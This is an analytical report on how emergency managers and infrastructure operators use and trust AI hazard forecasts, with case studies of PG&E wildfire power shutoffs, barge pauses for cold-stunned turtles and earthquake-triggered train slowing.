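Participants most wanted to use AI for prediction. They hoped it could project a disaster's direct and knock-on effects, so that they could decide what to do first and where to send resources. They also worried about accuracy, loss of human judgement and inexperienced staff who might not notice a language model's mistakes. Since their experience was mostly with language models, it isn't clear how far these worries apply to hazard models. The two kinds of system need to be assessed separately, because a chatbot inventing a shelter's address is not evidence about a flood model that developers have tested against decades of river records.

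The workshops were part of an initiative to promote useful AI in emergency management, so they may have attracted people who were already interested in it. Participants described their hopes and fears, but the workshops did not test whether an AI forecast would change anyone's evacuation decision.

A Virginia Tech case study, *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), also drew on workshops with US emergency managers. It describes uses of AI to improve hazard forecasts and plan evacuation routes, and of ChatGPT in training. ChatGPT made training more engaging and efficient but raised concerns about errors and over-reliance. Most practitioners were cautious about AI in general because they couldn't see how it reached its conclusions and feared bias. They wanted it to supplement human judgement when lives were at stake. This view is about who should decide,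 so a manager who holds it could still rely heavily on an AI forecast.

In the only experiment among these studies, published in *Risk Analysis*, Zhong and Xu tested how 322 Chinese emergency officials responded to AI recommendations. They varied whether the recommendation's reasoning matched the way officials reason and whether it expressed empathy, and showed each official one of the four combinations. Matching reasoning made officials much more likely to adopt the recommendation, while empathy had a weaker effect of its own.

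Zhong and Xu argue that familiar reasoning matters because it gives officials a rationale they can defend if the decision goes wrong. This is plausible, but their experiment varied the reasoning and the empathy, not the officials' liability, so officials may have found familiar reasoning more convincing. A recommendation can follow an official's usual reasoning and still be wrong. The experiment also tested only advice on what to do, so it doesn't show how officials would treat a flood probability given without advice.

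### Who answers for a wrong decision

Emergency managers expect more blame for ignoring a forecast that comes true than for acting on one that fails. Wernstedt and colleagues asked some managers to imagine that they had spent heavily to prepare for a forecast flood that never came, and 18% were worried about their jobs. Among managers who imagined ignoring the forecast and then suffering a destructive flood, 64% were worried.

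Managers may not predict their own reactions to a false alarm well. When asked about a hypothetical one, 18% expected it to make them less willing to act on a similar forecast. Among those asked about a manager in another county, 48% expected that person to become less willing. Managers may therefore be more sensitive to false alarms than they admit.

The survey suggests that fear of blame pushes managers towards acting, but this depends on the probability. Suppose an official cares only about blame and nobody blames her for a decision that turns out well. Call the blame for a false alarm F, the blame for a miss M and the probability of the hazard p. Acting then brings an expected blame of (1 − p) × F, and not acting brings p × M. She will act when

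p > F / (F + M)

An emergency manager who wants to avoid blame, and expects four times as much for a miss as for a false alarm, will act when the forecast probability is above 20%. The cost–loss rule might put the right threshold at 5% for a cheap precaution that saves lives, and at 40% for an expensive one that prevents modest damage. Using 20% in both cases would make her act too rarely in the first, leaving the public less protected, and too often in the second.

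AI guidance can change how much blame an emergency manager expects. Suppose the official forecast predicts that a hurricane will miss her county, but an AI model with a better recent record predicts landfall there. If she follows the official forecast and the storm hits, she can say she relied on the national experts. But if she orders an evacuation because of the AI model and the storm misses, she will have to explain the decision alone. Following the official forecast therefore protects her better from blame, even when the AI model is more likely to be right.

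The incentive could reverse as AI guidance becomes routine. Once an office has adopted a model, an official who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will have to justify the decision. Some of the clinicians in the simulated emergencies already worried about this. A manager may also rely on AI guidance without knowing it when forecasters have used it in the official forecast.

Greenberg and Anderson propose, among other principles, that public officials remain accountable for decisions based on AI output. This keeps officials from using a vendor's software as an excuse. But it is unfair to hold a rural agency's only employee responsible for a flaw she could not have found. Her share of the responsibility should depend on what she could have known and checked in the time available. The developer should answer for undisclosed weaknesses, and the forecast office for how it used and explained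 the guidance.

In a pilot described in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026), municipal staff asked who would be responsible if an AI recommendation was wrong. Working that out afterwards requires a record of what each person saw. The system, which uses a language model to turn hazard data into advice, logged the time, model version and data sources for every recommendation. Lim reports that this increased the staff's trust, which averaged 4.4 out of 5. Such a log can show what the system recommended and when, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. It would be more useful if it also recorded the forecaster's doubts and the manager's reasons for following or rejecting the advice.

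### Ten minutes' notice at the Indiana State Fair

In August 2011, strong winds from a thunderstorm brought down the stage during a concert at the Indiana State Fair, killing seven people and injuring 58. Emergency managers had about ten minutes' notice of a severe storm but did not evacuate the venue, according to HSToday's *Embedding Meteorologists and Hydrologists into Emergency Operations*. This account does not involve AI. Since the managers already had a warning, a more accurate forecast would have helped only if it had come earlier or persuaded officials to act.

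HSToday argues that the outcome could have been far different if the managers had stayed in close contact with a meteorologist, on site or assigned to the event, before and during the concert. That is easier to say in hindsight, and ten minutes is very little time to move a concert crowd even if someone gives the order at once. But the argument fits Galluppi and colleagues' finding that informal advance notice from forecasters influences emergency managers even more than formal notice does. A meteorologist at the fairground could have told officials that a dangerous storm was possible well before the formal notice, when they still had time to prepare the crowd to leave.

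Officials at such an event also have an incentive to wait. Stopping a concert causes immediate and obvious disruption, and if the storm then misses, thousands of people will know who sent them home. An official with the 20% blame threshold would let the show continue at a 10% chance of dangerous wind, although the lives at risk could justify stopping it at a much lower probability.

An AI tool that estimates the chance of damaging wind an hour ahead could give organisers more time, but only if someone at the venue is watching it and has the authority to stop the show. Organisers can assign that person before the gates open and agree on the probability at which they will clear the stands. An official who stops the concert at that probability can defend the decision even if the storm misses, because she followed a plan her superiors had already approved.

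## How operators of power, water and transport systems use AI forecasts

Companies that run power, water and transport systems face the same hazards every year, so they write operating rules and revise them after each event. They usually know roughly what an interruption costs. They also control the equipment, so they can act within minutes without having to persuade the public to do anything. Many have a regulator who can later demand the forecast, the threshold they used and their reasons for acting. Because the action is often a switch or a brake signal, a computer can carry out part of it.

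### Cutting power before a line starts a fire

Since 2018, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a utility in northern and central California, has cut power to parts of its grid during severe dry winds so that a branch hitting a line can't start a wildfire. It increasingly uses AI to refine the forecasts it bases these shutoffs on, according to Local News Matters' *PG&E uses artificial intelligence to weigh elevated fire risk* (2026).

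Only some of the models PG&E uses to forecast fire risk are AI. According to the company's *Predicting Risk, Preventing Impact* (2026), it starts with a numerical weather model that covers just over five days. Machine learning then adjusts the forecast to a finer grid and to about 1,500 of the company's weather stations. Three more machine-learning models estimate the chance that the weather will cause a power failure in a small area in a given hour, the chance that the failure will start a fire, and the chance that the fire will become catastrophic. A contractor, Technosylva, also simulates about 100 million possible fires a day, but PG&E doesn't describe those simulations as machine learning.

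PG&E multiplies the three probabilities and scales up the result:

fire score = chance of power failure × chance it starts a fire × chance the fire becomes catastrophic × 1,000

If the three probabilities were 20%, 10% and 30%, the score would be 6. Multiplying also compounds errors, so if each probability were a fifth too high, the score would be 73% too high.

In its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026), PG&E puts the threshold for this score at 6 in a flow chart and at 7 in part of the text. A reader therefore can't tell what should happen to a line that scores 6.5. The score matters only where the forecast already meets six minimum conditions:

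| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---:|
| Sustained wind | Above 19 mph |
| Relative humidity | Below 30% |
| Moisture in small dead twigs | Below 9% |
| Moisture in thicker dead branches | Below 12% |
| Index of how green the vegetation is | Below 0.36 |
| Chance that a fire would become catastrophic | Above 20% |

In such an area, PG&E considers cutting power to a line if the fire score is over the threshold. Dangerous trees and faulty equipment that crews haven't yet dealt with raise the score. PG&E also considers a shutoff if Technosylva's simulations show a fire spreading faster than about 0.4 mph with flames over 10 feet long, even when a fault is unlikely. This second test covers accidents that are hard to forecast, such as an animal touching a wire.

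PG&E chose the threshold by running 68 versions of its rules through years of past weather and studying more than 2,500 shutoffs the rules would have caused. It wanted to catch as many high-wind fires linked to its equipment as it could without cutting power too often. The chosen rules would have cut power ahead of several of California's worst recent fires, including the Camp Fire. But PG&E used those same fires to choose the threshold, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new fires would be. That test needs fires from after 2023, when the data end, and a successful shutoff programme leaves few of those to study.

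The slides include one direct test of the model that predicts power failures. When PG&E compares an hour that had a failure with one that didn't, the model gives the hour with the failure a higher probability about 72% of the time, or 84% for failures caused by vegetation. Guessing would get 50%. The model can evidently rank hours by risk, but this doesn't show that its probabilities are calibrated, and there are far too few catastrophic fires to check the final score this way. A threshold based on past scores can work without calibrated probabilities, but PG&E updates two of the three models every year and needs to retest the threshold each time, as with a flood-aid trigger.

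### The shutoff of July 2026

The winds that lead PG&E to cut power usually blow from the land towards the sea. On Monday 13 July 2026, its forecasts began to show a strong, dry wind from the sea instead. The forecast worsened too late for PG&E to give emergency agencies the 48 to 72 hours' notice that state guidelines require. It phoned county emergency offices that evening and opened its emergency centre at 6 am on Tuesday.

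Other forecasters didn't all agree about the danger. Federal fire forecasters rated the risk as high in parts of the Bay Area, and the National Weather Service's Los Angeles office issued a warning for mountains in Santa Barbara County. Two other Weather Service offices mentioned the fire danger but decided not to issue a watch or warning.

In the last 12 hours before a planned shutoff, PG&E's staff switch from forecasts to live measurements. A lead meteorologist then summarises the evidence for an officer in charge, who decides whether to cut the power. The company approved this shutoff at 12:30 pm on Wednesday, and the first circuit lost power 12 minutes later. The shutoff affected 5,186 customers in eight counties, including 151 enrolled in a programme for people who need electricity for medical reasons. One circuit was off for more than 27 hours. About a third of the 7,790 customers PG&E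 had warned kept their power, and switching equipment spared nearly 23,000 others by isolating the risky stretches of line.

Gusts reached 55 mph near the affected lines, but crews who inspected them before restoring power found no wind damage. The shutoff could still have been justified, because the rule acts on small probabilities, but such a rule is hard to check. Once the power is off, nobody can observe whether a live line would have started a fire, so the damage inspectors find is the closest available evidence. PG&E could compare how often crews find damage with how often its model predicted power failures, but it would need many shutoffs to learn much.

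The California Public Utilities Commission requires PG&E to explain how the benefit of a power shutoff outweighed the harm. The company uses a tool that divides the potential harm from a wildfire by the potential harm from the outage. All 24 local circuits under consideration scored above 1, which supported a shutoff. However, the inputs PG&E lists for this tool don't include the chance that a line will start a fire. If the tool does leave this out, it compares the harm from the outage with the full harm from a fire, whereas the cost–loss rule would first multiply the harm from a fire by the probability of one. Many circuits near homes could then score above 1 on days when a fire is very unlikely.

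Staff can also depart from the thresholds. They may consider a shutoff in an area where the predicted wind is 2 mph below the threshold, because the weather model tends to underestimate strong winds. The lead meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even where the tool calculates that the outage would do more harm than a fire, because each simulation covers only eight hours and can understate the fire damage. Both exceptions lead to more shutoffs. The commission has declined to set a minimum wind speed, reasoning that the utility knows its own equipment best.

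Khan, Mohsenian-Rad and Parvania trained a machine-learning model on utilities' reports to work out how utilities decide to shut off power. They argue that these decisions often lack transparency and consistency, and the two thresholds in the July report support their complaint. But some discretion was reasonable that week, because a strict rule would have applied in conditions that its designers had studied less. PG&E had checked its rules closely against winds from the land, and this wind came from the other direction. Nine of the 16 local circuits that lost power were also entirely outside the districts that the state classes as having a high fire threat.

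### Pausing barges for cold-stunned turtles

A barge channel runs through the Laguna Madre, a shallow lagoon on the Texas coast. When a strong cold front chills the water, sea turtles become too lethargic to swim, and they float to the surface, where boats can hit them (FOX 26 Houston, *Cold-stunned sea turtles rescued from Texas coast during winter storm*).

Researchers at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi began developing an AI model in 2006 to predict cold-water events. According to Nunez in *Cold Water Prediction*, it uses neural networks trained on water and air temperatures from a station with a 20-year record. The networks predict the water temperature from recent measurements and the forecast air temperature. Air temperature is a good predictor because the water is shallow and cools quickly.

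The barge companies' association asks its members to pause if the prediction shows that the water is likely to stay below a threshold temperature for more than 24 hours. The threshold was originally 40°F, roughly where fish are at risk. In 2017 researchers proposed raising it to 46°F to protect turtles as well, and the association agreed, even though a higher threshold means more pauses.

The first pause took place on 8–10 January 2010, with 48 hours' notice, according to *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* (McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom, 2024). The model now gives up to 120 hours' notice, which helps companies redirect cargo and helps rescue groups contact volunteers. Government agencies use the prediction when they discuss the timing of a pause with the companies. The pause is voluntary, so any company can choose to carry on.

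Barge companies' incentives are the reverse of PG&E's. A utility may have to pay for a fire that its lines start, while its customers bear much of the cost of an outage, so it has a reason to cut power too readily. A barge company bears the cost of waiting and gains almost nothing directly when a turtle survives. If it considered only its own costs and losses, it would never pause, however accurate the forecast, so the programme depends on the agreement as much as on the AI.

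Its worst test was Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. The software was so outdated that researchers were calculating predictions by hand. They correctly predicted the initial drop in temperature but expected the cold to end sooner than it did. The storm stunned more than 13,000 turtles, a record. Nunez believes the automated system, which was still unfinished, would probably have led to a recommendation for a longer pause, but nobody can be sure.

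The new system was ready by the following winter. In February 2022 it correctly predicted the drop and how long it would last. The Coast Guard issued a notice to mariners, the association asked its members to change their operations, and rescuers saved more than 400 turtles. These accounts come from people close to the project and don't include the model's average error or the number of companies that paused. It's also impossible to tell from them how many turtles the pause saved and how many volunteers saved.

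The end of a cold spell is still particularly hard to predict several days ahead. Marrero Colominas, Vicens-Miquel and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncertainty Quantifications of the Onset and Offset of Cold-Stunning Events* that users asked for estimates of uncertainty. To provide them, the researchers use an ensemble of neural networks, some of which receive slightly warmer or cooler air temperature forecasts. The range runs from the earliest to the latest time at which any network's prediction crosses the threshold. If the range for the end of a cold spell ran from Tuesday to Thursday, a company could plan for Thursday and restart sooner if lagoon sensors showed that the water had warmed.

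A temperature threshold also doesn't account for how many turtles are in the water. In KRIS 6 News' *Major cold-stunning event expected to impact thousands of sea turtles*, a rehabilitation worker said that a mild winter could leave more turtles in the bays when a freeze arrived. After such a winter, it would make sense to pause at a lower probability of cold water than usual.

### Slowing trains before the shaking arrives

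Barge companies have days to discuss a prediction, but a railway has only seconds to act on an earthquake warning. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, an early warning system for the West Coast that doesn't depend on AI. Sensors detect the fast, mostly harmless waves from an earthquake that has already begun, and software estimates how strongly the slower, damaging waves will shake each place.

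BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, connected its trains to ShakeAlert. According to BART, a server automatically signals trains to slow down if the expected shaking is above level IV (light shaking) on the Mercalli intensity scale. Trains that normally run at up to 70 mph drop to about 27 mph. A train at 27 mph has about 15% of the kinetic energy it has at 70, so slowing helps even if the train can't stop in time. Operators then hold the train or drive it slowly to the next station, and crews inspect the track before normal service resumes.

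Metrolink, which runs trains around Los Angeles, has had a similar system on all its own lines since 2023, according to Passenger Transport's *Metrolink’s Earthquake Warning System Proves Life-Saving Potential*. Metro Magazine's *Metrolink Uses Earthquake Safety Technology for Great California ShakeOut* describes a drill in which the system slowed trains to 20 mph or less for several minutes and then lifted the restriction.

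There is little evidence yet of how much harm automatic slowing prevents. BART's system activated for a magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Napa in 2014, but it was 3:20 am and no trains were running. The delays from slowing trains are easier to estimate. Hoodline's *East Bay quake jolts commute as BART slows systemwide* (2026) reported that after an earthquake in February 2026, BART ran trains slowly during track inspections and told passengers to expect delays of up to 20 minutes. A false alarm should not delay passengers longer than that, since staff can cut the inspections short once they know there was no earthquake.

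ShakeAlert produced such a false alarm on 4 December 2025, when it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that hadn't happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) confirms that the alert reached people's phones but doesn't mention any effect on trains. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that it was the first alert the system had delivered when there was no earthquake at all.

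The earthquake alert system needs data from at least four sensors before it issues an alert, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. Five sensors appeared to agree on the Nevada quake, but USGS found that three gave false readings because of the same communications fault, the fourth had a faulty instrument and the fifth picked up local noise. The five readings therefore came from only three separate failures. AI models that share training data can similarly agree on the same error.

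Staff were on watch that day, but they could check the data only after the alert had gone out. Waiting for their check would have prevented the false alarm, but if ShakeAlert always waited, every real warning would come too late for people close to the earthquake. USGS is working on better ways for the software to recognise false signals without delaying alerts.

### When to follow a rule and when to leave it to a person

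An automatic rule suits slowing trains because a short delay would remove most of the benefit, a false alarm does little harm, and staff can reverse the action within minutes. Bob Doncom, who chairs an AI group at the marine engineers' institute IMarEST (2026), said of AI at sea that a "human in the loop is absolutely brilliant – unless you can’t afford the time". He gave the example of avoiding collisions, which leaves about as little time as an earthquake warning.

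PG&E divides its decisions in much the same way. Some of its lines shut off automatically within a tenth of a second when a branch strikes them. That is too fast for a person to approve, and it requires no forecast because the branch has already hit the line. A planned shutoff takes days to prepare and can leave someone without working medical equipment for a day, so PG&E leaves the final decision to an officer.

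Having a person decide is worthwhile only if they can get information that the model lacks. PG&E's officers sometimes have such information. In May 2026, the company approved another shutoff partly because of live reports that several fires had already started, according to its *PSPS Post Event Report* (2026). More generally, the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board (2026), which advises California on utilities' fire safety, describes utilities combining forecasts and thresholds with field observations and expert judgement. An officer who saw only the model's score would have no better basis for a decision than the rule, and inconsistency might make their decisions worse.

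Operators can automate some steps and leave others to people. A utility could let a low threshold trigger less disruptive steps, such as warning hospitals and calling in crews, and leave the decision to shut off power to an officer. PG&E's phone calls on 13 July were a step of this kind. If PG&E used a lower threshold for formal notices than for shutoffs, emergency agencies would have more time to prepare, but they would also receive more notices of shutoffs that never happened.

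The same approach could help with reservoirs, where the action is harder to reverse. A dam operator who releases water before a storm makes room for the flood, but can't get the water back if the rain falls elsewhere. Suppose later rain nearly always replaces the first 5% of a reservoir's storage. The operator could release that much whenever an AI forecast of heavy rain passed an agreed probability, and have an engineer decide whether to release more. A wrong forecast would waste little water, and the engineer could wait for newer forecasts before deciding.

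Operators have much less need to rely on a forecast when restarting a system than when stopping it. Before restarting, PG&E waits for the wind to fall and inspects its lines, and BART inspects its track. Once the equipment is in a safe state, waiting for a measurement prolongs the disruption but doesn't add danger. Predictions of when a hazard will end still help operators plan for crews and cargo.

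Operators can also check whether their overrides help by recording each one with the reason for it and later comparing the result with what would have happened under the rule. PG&E already reports the threshold, the forecast and the actual weather for each circuit, so much of the data for this exists. The company could build a correction into the model if overrides based on a suspected error in the wind forecast usually proved right, or stop allowing such overrides if they usually proved wrong.

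### Evidence on operators' own trust

These cases show what operators did, but not how much they trusted the AI, since a utility's staff may just be following company procedure. The Texas barge companies are more informative because they pause voluntarily and have done so repeatedly since 2010, although they may have been protecting their reputation or hoping to avoid compulsory rules. McGovern and colleagues see the turtle programme as a chance to study how trust in its AI model developed.

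Most studies of trust in AI hazard guidance have asked people other than infrastructure operators. AI2ES counts operators among the users of such guidance, but the participants in its hail and storm-mode studies were forecasters. Fog can be costly for shipping and aviation, yet Wirz and colleagues showed their AI fog prototype, which wasn't in operational use, to Weather Service forecasters rather than ship pilots or port managers. In the road-salting experiments, participants played the part of a road manager, so we can't tell from them what a real manager would do with a budget and a crew to protect.

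A European project called THEMIS 5.0 consulted port operators about AI, though not specifically about hazard forecasts. Ruston McAleer and Borotis report that the operators wanted models that stay stable when conditions change, and worried about tools that favour certain vessels or companies. Such favouritism would also matter in a storm, because a tool that recommends which berths to close first affects who loses money. The project's account doesn't give the number of operators who held these views.

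Replay experiments would suit utility officers as well as forecasters who issue warnings. Researchers could alter the AI fire score for a few old windstorms and record what other evidence the officers asked to see before following or overruling the score.
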